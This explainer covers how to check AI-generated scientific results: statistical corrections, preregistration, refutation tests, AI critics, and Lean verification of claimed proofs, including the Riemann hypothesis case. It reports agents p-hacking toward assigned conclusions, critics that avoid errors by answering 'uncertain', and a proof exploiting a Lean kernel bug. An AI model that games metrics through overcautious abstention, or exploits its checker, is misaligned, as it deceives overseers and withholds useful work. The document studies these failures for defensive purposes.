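In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed and the other to find no connection. Both succeeded with defensible methods, the first with a p-value of 0.0006 and the second with 0.855. A few dozen tries on pure noise would rarely produce a p-value as low as 0.0006. The association may well be in the data but depend on what else the analyst adjusts for, and counting the tries would not show which analysis was right.

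Human researchers select results too. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles and found that, of those using statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null results in the abstract, while over 90% highlighted significant ones. AI mainly changes the effort involved, since each extra analysis used to take somebody's time.

### Correcting for the number of tests

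The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.0005%, which keeps the chance of any false discovery across the batch below 5%. (Physicists' five-sigma rule was a rough allowance for the same problem.) But with the same data, only about four of the 100 true effects would pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, tolerates some false discoveries but limits their share. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by the target rate. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that one and all the smaller ones. Here are ten invented p-values with a target of 5%:

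| Rank | P-value | Limit | Within limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7–10 | 0.12 or more | 0.035–0.050 | No | No |

The fourth result exceeds its own limit but is accepted because the fifth is within its limit. Ten tests of pure noise would produce, on average, 0.25 p-values below 0.025, which is 5% of the five accepted results. Six of these results would have passed an uncorrected 5% threshold, and only one would have passed with a Bonferroni correction.

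For the 10,000 hypotheses, the methods compare as follows, assuming that all the true effects are equally large:

| Method | True effects found | True effects missed | False discoveries | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 80 | 20 | 495 | 86% |
| 0.5% threshold, same data | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5% threshold, 70% more data | 80 | 20 | 50 | 38% |
| 5% threshold and an equal replication | 64 | 36 | 25 | 28% |
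| 5% threshold and the larger replication | 76 | 24 | 2.5 | 3% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% target | 11 | 89 | 0.6 | 5% |
| Bonferroni | 4 | 96 | 0.05 | 1% |

The larger replication does best because it uses its new data on the few hypotheses that have already passed a test. A system with only one dataset and no way to collect more can't do this.

Both corrections need the full list of tests. If the system reports only the 575 p-values that were below 5%, the limit for the largest is 575 ÷ 575 × 5% = 5%, so Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all 575, and 86% of them are still false.

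The procedure also needs all the p-values at once, but an AI research system may test hypotheses one at a time. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses a method called LORD, which gives the system an error budget. Each test uses some of the budget and each discovery restores some, so the threshold tightens during a run of failures. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, a fixed 5% threshold gave a false discovery rate of 41%, while LORD kept it near 1%. LORD was stricter than the 5% target rate required, so it probably missed some true effects.

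Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, found that AI systems looking for patterns in how other AI models behave had false discovery rates between 40% and 95% without correction. They then retested each proposed pattern on new data and applied a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that works even when the hypotheses are related. This version uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is like the winnings from a $1 bet that a pattern is real. The bettor can't expect to gain if there is no pattern, so a large sum is evidence for one. With ten hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single discovery needs $100, but five together need only $20 each. The correction brought the rates close to the target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. A new method, DISCO, recovered some of them by adjusting to the number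 of hypotheses the system had tested.

No correction can fix a test that doesn't suit the data. *Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values in a dataset but still fitted a straight line. Those values made the slope highly significant, while a rank-based test found no significant trend. Ding and colleagues point out that software now computes p-values automatically, but nothing comparable decides whether the test was appropriate.

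Ioannidis's model includes a term for such errors. If a tenth of the hypotheses that should have failed pass anyway because of flawed analysis or selective reporting, the false discovery rate in the main example rises from 86% to 95%. Tightening the threshold to 0.5% then lowers it only to 93%, even if the power stays at 80%, because most of the remaining false discoveries come from those flaws rather than from chance.

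### Test data, plans and logs

One way to deal with unreported analyses is to let the system try any number of them on part of the data and then test its choice once on the rest. A useless drug then has only a 5% chance of passing the final test, however many analyses the system tried. This protection weakens if the system sees the result and tries again. After 20 independent attempts, each on new data with no real effect, the chance of at least one false success is back to 64%. Reusing the same test data also lets the system adapt to chance patterns in that data.

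Telling an agent not to look at the test data is a weak safeguard. Sargsyan built a sandbox in which the test files do not exist while the agent's code runs, and the code could not read them even when given their exact location. But the sandbox can't hide a public dataset that comes with a software library. Separate test data also doesn't help if all of it shares the same fault, such as a badly calibrated instrument.

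Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the results. It stops a researcher from presenting the best of 20 analyses as the only one planned. It doesn't reduce the number of false hypotheses, so a system that preregistered all 10,000 tests would still announce 495 false discoveries. But readers would know how many tests to correct for. Preregistration also works only if the plan comes first, and an agent can run an analysis in minutes and then register the version that worked.

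*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) addresses this problem in studies that use a language model to produce or label data, where a researcher can adjust the prompt until the desired result appears. The paper proposes that researchers commit to an analysis using the next model before it is released, so that they can't tune the prompt on it first.

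A complete log of runs shows how many analyses the system tried, including those that failed. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log with data held back until the search is over, so that readers can distinguish improvements that hold up on new data from ones that fit only a single sample. Bertran and colleagues would go further and publish the results of all reasonable analyses, so that readers can see whether most of them agree. But a log covers only the runs recorded in it, so if someone starts the system ten times and submits only the log from the best session, readers can't see the other nine.

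### Trying to refute the claim

Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce a polished analysis with almost no effort can attack it just as easily. They would require every claim from an AI-assisted data analysis to come with a serious attempt to refute it, and would have reviewers use agents to try to disprove the main result.

A good refutation test is one that a true claim would survive and a false one would probably fail. For the first section's claim that a blood pressure drug slows memory loss, one such test is to check whether patients on the drug also break fewer arms. The drug has no obvious way to prevent broken arms, so if they do, doctors may be prescribing it to healthier people. Rerunning the original analysis with slightly different settings would be a much weaker test, because healthier patients would produce the same result every time.

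Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend a similar test of the whole research process. Researchers can shuffle the data so that no real effect remains, run the system from start to finish, and count how often it reports a discovery. If it does so in 640 of 1,000 shuffled datasets, its reported discoveries have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.6, whatever their p-values. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of hidden analyses without counting them. The test can miss errors that shuffling removes, such as the bias from healthier patients.

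A system called POPPER designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and combines the results using e-values. Fa and Culjak report that it did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But POPPER works only with existing databases, and they think many claims need a new experiment. For example, two agents can argue indefinitely from the same survey about whether vitamin D affects depression, but a randomized trial could show whether it does.

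Agents may also be poor at changing course when evidence refutes an idea. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of 619 scientific reasoning tasks. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and used contradictory evidence to change their output in only 26%. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), which gives as much credit for a sound null result as for a positive one, found that four coding agents ran and documented analyses competently but were weak at controls, robustness checks and falsifiability.

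### Critics that answer "uncertain"

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested whether adding AI critics makes AI-generated claims more reliable. It covered three domains: checking biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments, and judging whether an idea is new. Its pipelines used five language models to propose, criticise and try to falsify claims.

The pipelines avoided false claims largely by declining to decide. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and answered "uncertain", which greatly increased false negatives. Many conditions had no accepted claims, so their false discovery rate was undefined. GPT-5.4, by contrast, called nearly all the claims valid, and 75% of those it accepted were false. A critic that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it receives, so GPT-5.4's approval carried almost no information.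 Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate for all five models.

Newer models may be better critics, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on the model. Madras and colleagues, like Sargsyan, use the standard definition of the false discovery rate, which is zero when a system accepts nothing. A critic that answered "uncertain" to all 575 discoveries in the main example would therefore get a perfect score while missing all 80 true effects.

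Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) argue in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that an unsupported scientific conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion. Whether it does depends on the costs that the acceptance rule assigns to false leads and missed effects. Suppose one critic passes 60 of the 80 true effects and 15 false ones, a false discovery rate of 20%, while another passes only four true effects and nothing false, a rate of 0%. If following up a false lead costs $1 million and missing a true effect costs $5 million, the first critic's mistakes cost $115 million and the second's cost $380 million. The second critic misses 56 more true effects but avoids 15 false leads, so it would be the better choice only if a false lead cost more than about 3.7 times as much as a missed effect.

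A false discovery rate is therefore not very informative unless the false negatives are reported with it. Some benchmarks already penalise excessive caution. *DISCERN* (2026) tests agents on real scientific datasets and deducts marks for rejecting sound data as well as for missing flaws.

Nobody knows how many true effects a system misses in real research, but developers can estimate the rate by planting known effects in test data. *CriticAL* (2024) tested an automated critic of scientific models on datasets with and without a planted discrepancy. The critic's false positive rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and the planted discrepancies made it possible to measure how many it caught at each setting.

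## When does a computer-checked proof settle a claim?

A test on data always leaves some chance that an accepted claim is false. A mathematical proof leaves none if every step is correct, but somebody has to check the steps, and AI research systems can now write proofs too long for anyone to read. A formal proof avoids this problem because it is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step.

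Even strong AI systems need their proofs checked by computer. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it includes only papers whose errors have been found.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Large helper programs fill in routine steps and can search for whole arguments. A small program called the kernel checks everything they produce, and accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, a few axioms and fixed rules of logic. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel unfolds the definition of addition until both sides are the same number. A faulty helper program may waste time, but the kernel should reject any false step it produces.

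A proof can also use theorems that the kernel has already checked. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, holds nearly 300,000 of them in 2.5 million lines of code. Until recently, people wrote formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

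A computer-checked proof can settle a mathematical claim because the claim follows from definitions. A proof kernel cannot check whether a bird was in Essex or whether a laboratory made a new compound.

### An easier version of Goldbach's conjecture

A claim that a proof was checked in Lean can still mislead. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains that readers also have to ask other questions, starting with whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

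Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is 7 + 13. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a Lean version that is much easier to prove. In simplified form, it says that for each even number n there are primes p and q with p + q − n = 0. In ordinary arithmetic this is the same as p + q = n, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels that Karazoupis ran correctly accepted the proof, because it proves a true theorem, but that theorem isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Among 999,998 even numbers tested, 3 + 3 gave the correct total only for 6.

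A misstatement can also turn a true theorem into a false one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A one-line disproof of that version could be mistaken for a disproof of Fermat's theorem. Reviewers of a claimed proof should therefore check whether the formal statement is easier to prove than the original claim, and reviewers of a claimed disproof should check whether it is stronger.

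How hard it is to check that a formal statement means what it should depends on how much of the subject Mathlib already defines. At the time of Buzzard's post, a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is good evidence that the definitions don't accidentally leave a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would exist. It is no evidence that the definitions don't allow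 too many groups onto the list, since that mistake would only make the list easier to prove complete.

Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the one in the paper's title. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 (13%) whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

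### Gaps, axioms and bugs

Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is useful for work in progress. It can also list every axiom that a theorem depends on, which exposes both these gaps and any assumption the author has added. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard axioms. An extra axiom may be legitimate, such as a published theorem that would take too long to formalise. But Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, estimated that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

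The checker can also fail. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no "sorry" but exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. (The conjecture is that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always reach 1.) Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could derive any theorem. Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of that report, according to their account as quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Days earlier, they had fixed a different kernel bug, which Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol.

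Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a hostile file could interfere with its own checking. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in its "malicious" category and recommends the tool comparator. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file, and comparator tests whether the submitted theorem matches it and whether the proof is still valid outside the author's own files. This precaution may be stricter than current AI systems require, since Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

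Other people have written their own kernels, so a reviewer can run several and hope that they don't share a bug. But the kernels all implement the same logic, so a flaw in it would affect them all. One newer kernel, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under close human supervision. The argument is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. But a false theorem would now have to get past both kernels, and a translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs the original.

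### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is ½. If true, this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people announce proofs every year and that almost all are wrong.

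On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. The announcement came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, almost seven times as long as Mathlib. In the note, Alpöge put the written version at over 250,000 pages. Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026) reports that he admitted three days later that this was a joke. The code compiled, though he also admitted that it was full of junk.

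The statement was unusually easy to check, because Mathlib already had one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. It takes one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. (The function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one, so the statement leaves that point out.)

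A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether the formal statement is fixed in advance. Suppose one in 1,000 claimed proofs of a famous conjecture is right, and every right one passes the checks. If claimants write their own formal statements, and one wrong claim in 20 passes because its statement is too easy, a claim that passes has about a 2% chance of being right. If the statement is fixed in advance, and only one wrong claim in a million passes because of a bug, the odds that a passing claim is right are about 1,000 to 1.

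Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished most of the checks by that evening. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists each one with its result:

| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | Missing or broken code | No errors |
| Compare the library files with the official copies | An altered definition, for example of the zeta function | Identical, byte for byte |
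| List the axioms | A gap or an added assumption | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare the theorem with a separate statement | A theorem that only resembles the hypothesis | Exact match |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | A step that had avoided the kernel during compilation | All accepted |
| Run independently written kernels | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Three accepted it |

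The versions of con-leche and its translation that shipped with Lean could not process one of the proof's definitions and returned no verdict. An updated con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and a second tool had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement. The kernels ran on that export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. As part of the certification, experts in Lean and number theory also vouched for Mathlib's definition, a judgement that software can't make.

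Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and published the scripts so that others could repeat it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports machine results that largely duplicate Sutherland's, so it is unlikely that a badly configured computer produced either set. Rubinstein also searched the source for hidden assumptions and explained in ordinary mathematical language why the five formal statements mean what they should. One of them is the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of close relatives of the zeta function.

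Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude had also written con-leche. This shared reliance on Claude is less of a problem than the faulty clock shared by the two OPERA measurements, because the verdicts came from the kernels, not from Claude's opinion of the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks. One of the kernels that accepted the proof, nanoda, is also older than con-leche.

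On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein's check of this version took five hours and used all six kernels that come with Lean, including the two that had not accepted the first proof. The university's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, which isolates the code, but Sutherland ran the checks inside one and got the same result. The short proof is a rewrite of the long one, so it doesn't add a second argument for the hypothesis, and its main benefit is that people have far less to read.

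### A counterexample, nine readers and a panel

Some claims can be settled without a computer-checked proof. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. This determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

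Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample like this by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the check is extremely quick, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The evidence is equally strong whoever supplies it, so a reviewer doesn't need to know how Fable found the map or how often Fable had failed.

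The unit distance conjecture, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, also turned out to be false, but no single example could have shown it. It concerns the maximum number of pairs among n points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart, which Erdős thought grows only slightly faster than n. Refuting this takes an endless series of ever larger arrangements and an argument that the number of pairs keeps growing faster than Erdős allowed. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model produced such a refutation, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, as The Decoder reported that month. When a counterexample was announced that May, apparently this one, Buzzard first asked whether it was in Lean, and skybrian-links' *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* quotes the answer as "no".

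Expert readers know what the problem means, so they are less likely than a kernel to accept a proof of an easier problem in its place, but they are more likely to miss a bad step. If a proof had a fatal mistake and each of nine readers independently had an even chance of spotting it, all nine would miss it about once in 512 times. The risk is much greater if everyone in the field believes the mistaken claim, because the readers would then share the error. Expert reading is also slow, though AI can speed it up. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis went online. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

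A claim about quantum Yang–Mills theory needed both a proof-checking kernel and expert review. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written formal proof of this, which it gave to a panel of outside experts before it was published. The proof covers half of a famous prize problem, and the other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the experts to verify and explain the proof, trace the earlier work it used and decide how to publish it. The physicist David Gross chaired the five-member panel.

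Mathlib had no statement of this problem, so the panel spent much of its time checking whether the definitions matched those in physics. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A kernel could not have detected this, since the weaker theorem was also true. The panel wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The panel also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

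Some scientists objected that the panel had withheld the proof while checking it. On 25 November the panel released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, though it still thought a short, fixed delay was useful. The Riemann case suggests that early release is better for finding errors, because dozens of people could run the code in a day. The panel's best argument for a delay is that few outsiders can tell whether a proof's theorem is the one announced, even though most can test whether the proof compiles. A prominent note that nobody had yet checked the theorem's statement would have solved much of that problem without a delay.

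### Why the prize can wait

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory with its mass gap. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute appoints a committee to consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a refereed journal or the equivalent, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians broadly accept it. If a journal published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in mid-2027, the institute could not consider an award until mid-2029. It has awarded only one of the prizes so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted that proof online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he turned down the money.

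The two-year wait originally gave people time to find mistakes. Waiting will barely change the odds that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. But the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) explains that the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The rules also govern who gets the credit. Under the acceptance rule from the first section, mathematicians can use the theorem now while the institute waits, because a late prize does little harm but a prize to the wrong person would be hard to take back.

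Credit is harder to settle than correctness, since a kernel checks which theorems a proof uses but not who had the ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge, who had guided Claude for months, as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt, yet the Lean files for the two kinds of work could look much the same.

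Novelty also needs a separate check. Lean would have accepted formal versions of the Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found in the literature in 2025, even though they were not new. Nobody had to search the literature to know that the Riemann hypothesis was open, but a reviewer would have to search it to check whether a less famous result, such as the corollary in OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture, was new.

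Understanding the Riemann proof will take longest. Twenty-five Fields Medalists had already declared in September that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. The 265-page second draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 other hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so for now readers have to rely on Lean for those. Mathematicians can already remove the words "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" from the many theorems that begin with them. But the five new theorems don't cover more general L-functions, and anyone extending the method to those will probably need to know how it works.

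## How do reviewers' own motives affect the verdict?

People who judge claims, and the companies that announce the results, often have something to gain or lose from the verdict, unlike a proof checker such as Lean's kernel.

Reviewers may lean towards accepting a claim because they expect a share of the credit or funding for follow-up work, are loyal to the claimant, or hope the claim is true, as many birdwatchers did with the Arkansas woodpecker. They may lean towards rejecting it because a rival made it, because they would be embarrassed to accept a claim that proved wrong, or because the discovery would devalue skills that took them decades to learn. One person can have motives of both kinds. For example, a mathematician who judges an AI-written proof may enjoy free access to the company's models and also fear for the profession.

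An honest error doesn't depend on what the reviewer wants. If the California committee misjudged its Winter Wrens, it was probably because hardly anyone yet knew how to identify them, and members who hoped for the opposite verdict would have made the same mistake. A single verdict seldom shows whether a mistake was honest or motivated. Researchers can test for this by giving similar reviewers the same paper and changing only something that should make no difference to the verdict.

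### What exposing a motive proves

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true before anyone reviews it. An impartial reviewer accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so acceptance raises the chance to 90%. With invented rates for less impartial reviewers, the same verdicts count like this:

| Reviewer | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Chance the claim is true after acceptance | Chance after rejection |
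|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Eager to accept | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| Eager to reject | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |

Learning that the reviewer was eager to accept lowers the chance that the claim is true from 90% to 70%. Learning that the reviewer would have accepted anything returns it to 50%, where it stood before the review. It doesn't fall further, because the reviewer's motive isn't evidence that the claim is false. A verdict against the reviewer's own inclination is slightly stronger evidence than an impartial one.

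The Cornell Lab of Ornithology had announced that the ivory-billed woodpecker survived, so it had a strong motive to find another. That motive would have been a reason to give less weight to a second blurred video from its teams. But their years of failed searches are more convincing because the searchers badly wanted to succeed.

The Hastings case is less clear. *British Birds* seems to have gone against its own interest in 1962 when it attacked the suspect records, many of which it had printed in earlier decades, but that interest was probably small. The newest records were more than 30 years old, other editors had accepted them, and exposing a famous fraud would bring the journal credit as well as embarrassment.

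### Reviewers who like the result

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports an early experiment on this problem. Mahoney sent a short paper about an invented study of preschool children to 75 referees, all of whom had reviewed for a leading journal of behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists recommended rewarding children for good work, while their critics argued that rewards make children lose interest once the rewards stop. Every version of the paper had the same introduction and methods. Some referees read results that supported the behaviourists, and others read the same results with the labels swapped, so that they contradicted the behaviourists. A third group received no results and was told they were still in preparation. The last two groups read ambiguous results, one with a discussion that favoured the behaviourists and the other with a discussion that favoured their critics.

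The paper also contained a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. It divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Sixty-seven referees replied, and these were their average ratings, from 0 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Results the referees saw | Methods | Recommendation | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported behaviourists | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted behaviourists | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
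| None | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed, supportive discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed, critical discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees rated identical methods much lower when they disliked the outcome. They were also far more likely to notice an error that appeared in both papers, where eight children could not have been divided evenly into groups of three. Ten of 14 referees found it in the unwelcome paper, compared with 3 of 12 in the welcome one. An author who complained of bias would have had a good case, but the hostile referees were right about the error.

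The groups were small, and the last row is hard to explain simply, because those referees disliked the paper and still mostly missed the error. Mahoney also inferred the referees' views from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them.

Noise was at least as big a problem as bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the referees' agreement was 0.03 on the methods and 0.30 on whether to publish. They had predicted about 0.7 for both. An author may therefore blame a harsh review on a rival when another randomly chosen referee would have liked the paper.

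Reviewers may favour positive results even when their own theories are not at stake. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, rated its methods higher and found fewer of its errors. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, describes a later experiment at a psychology conference that also suggested a preference for positive results. An AI research system that reports mostly successes would benefit from this preference even if its reviewers had no opinion about AI.

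### The name on the paper

Vernon Smith won a Nobel prize in economics in 2002. Sabiou Inoua, one of Smith's former doctoral students, had 42 citations on Google Scholar when the two wrote a finance paper together, and Smith had more than 54,000, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper’s author is famous*. They submitted the paper to a journal whose invitations to reviewers named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, reported how many reviewers recommended rejection:

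| Author shown | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

If a paper needed two independent reviewers not to recommend rejection, it would pass 59% of the time under Smith's name and 12% under Inoua's. Medical reviewers also seem to favour prestige. Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* describes an experiment in which Kanu Okike and colleagues sent mock submissions to reviewers for an orthopaedic journal. The reviewers were more likely to recommend the paper when it carried distinguished authors' names than when it was anonymous.

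Reviewers who defer to a famous name may be making a reasonable inference rather than acting on a motive of their own, because a laureate's papers may be sound more often than a beginner's. But their job is to judge the paper. If they raise their marks because of the author's reputation, and the editor then considers it too, the reputation counts twice.

Reviewers might treat a paper labeled as AI-produced like one by an unknown author, or like one by a laureate if the AI came from a leading company. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Those experiments measured trust in people, so they don't show how much an AI label would lower trust in a scientific claim.

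A lower rating for work labelled as AI-generated isn't necessarily prejudice either. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts rated AI research proposals lower than papers that researchers had published in the same fields, even though they weren't told which was which. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, so good writing was a poor guide to whether an idea would work. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak and not merely overlooked. To measure prejudice, an experimenter would have to compare this blind gap with the gap when raters can see the labels, because only the difference between the two comes from the label.

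### Companies that check their own results

Kosmos's evaluators co-authored the paper about it, and Sakana announced its chip speedups before outsiders had run the code. Both could happen without anyone being dishonest. Under the acceptance rule from the first section, the odds a claim needs depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and the harm to a company differs from the harm to everyone else. If a false announcement would hurt a company about as much as losing the race to a competitor, the company could reasonably announce any claim that is more likely true than false. If wrongly relying on the claim would hurt users 20 times as much as missing it, they need odds of 20 to 1, so they could reach a different verdict from the company even if both agreed on the evidence.

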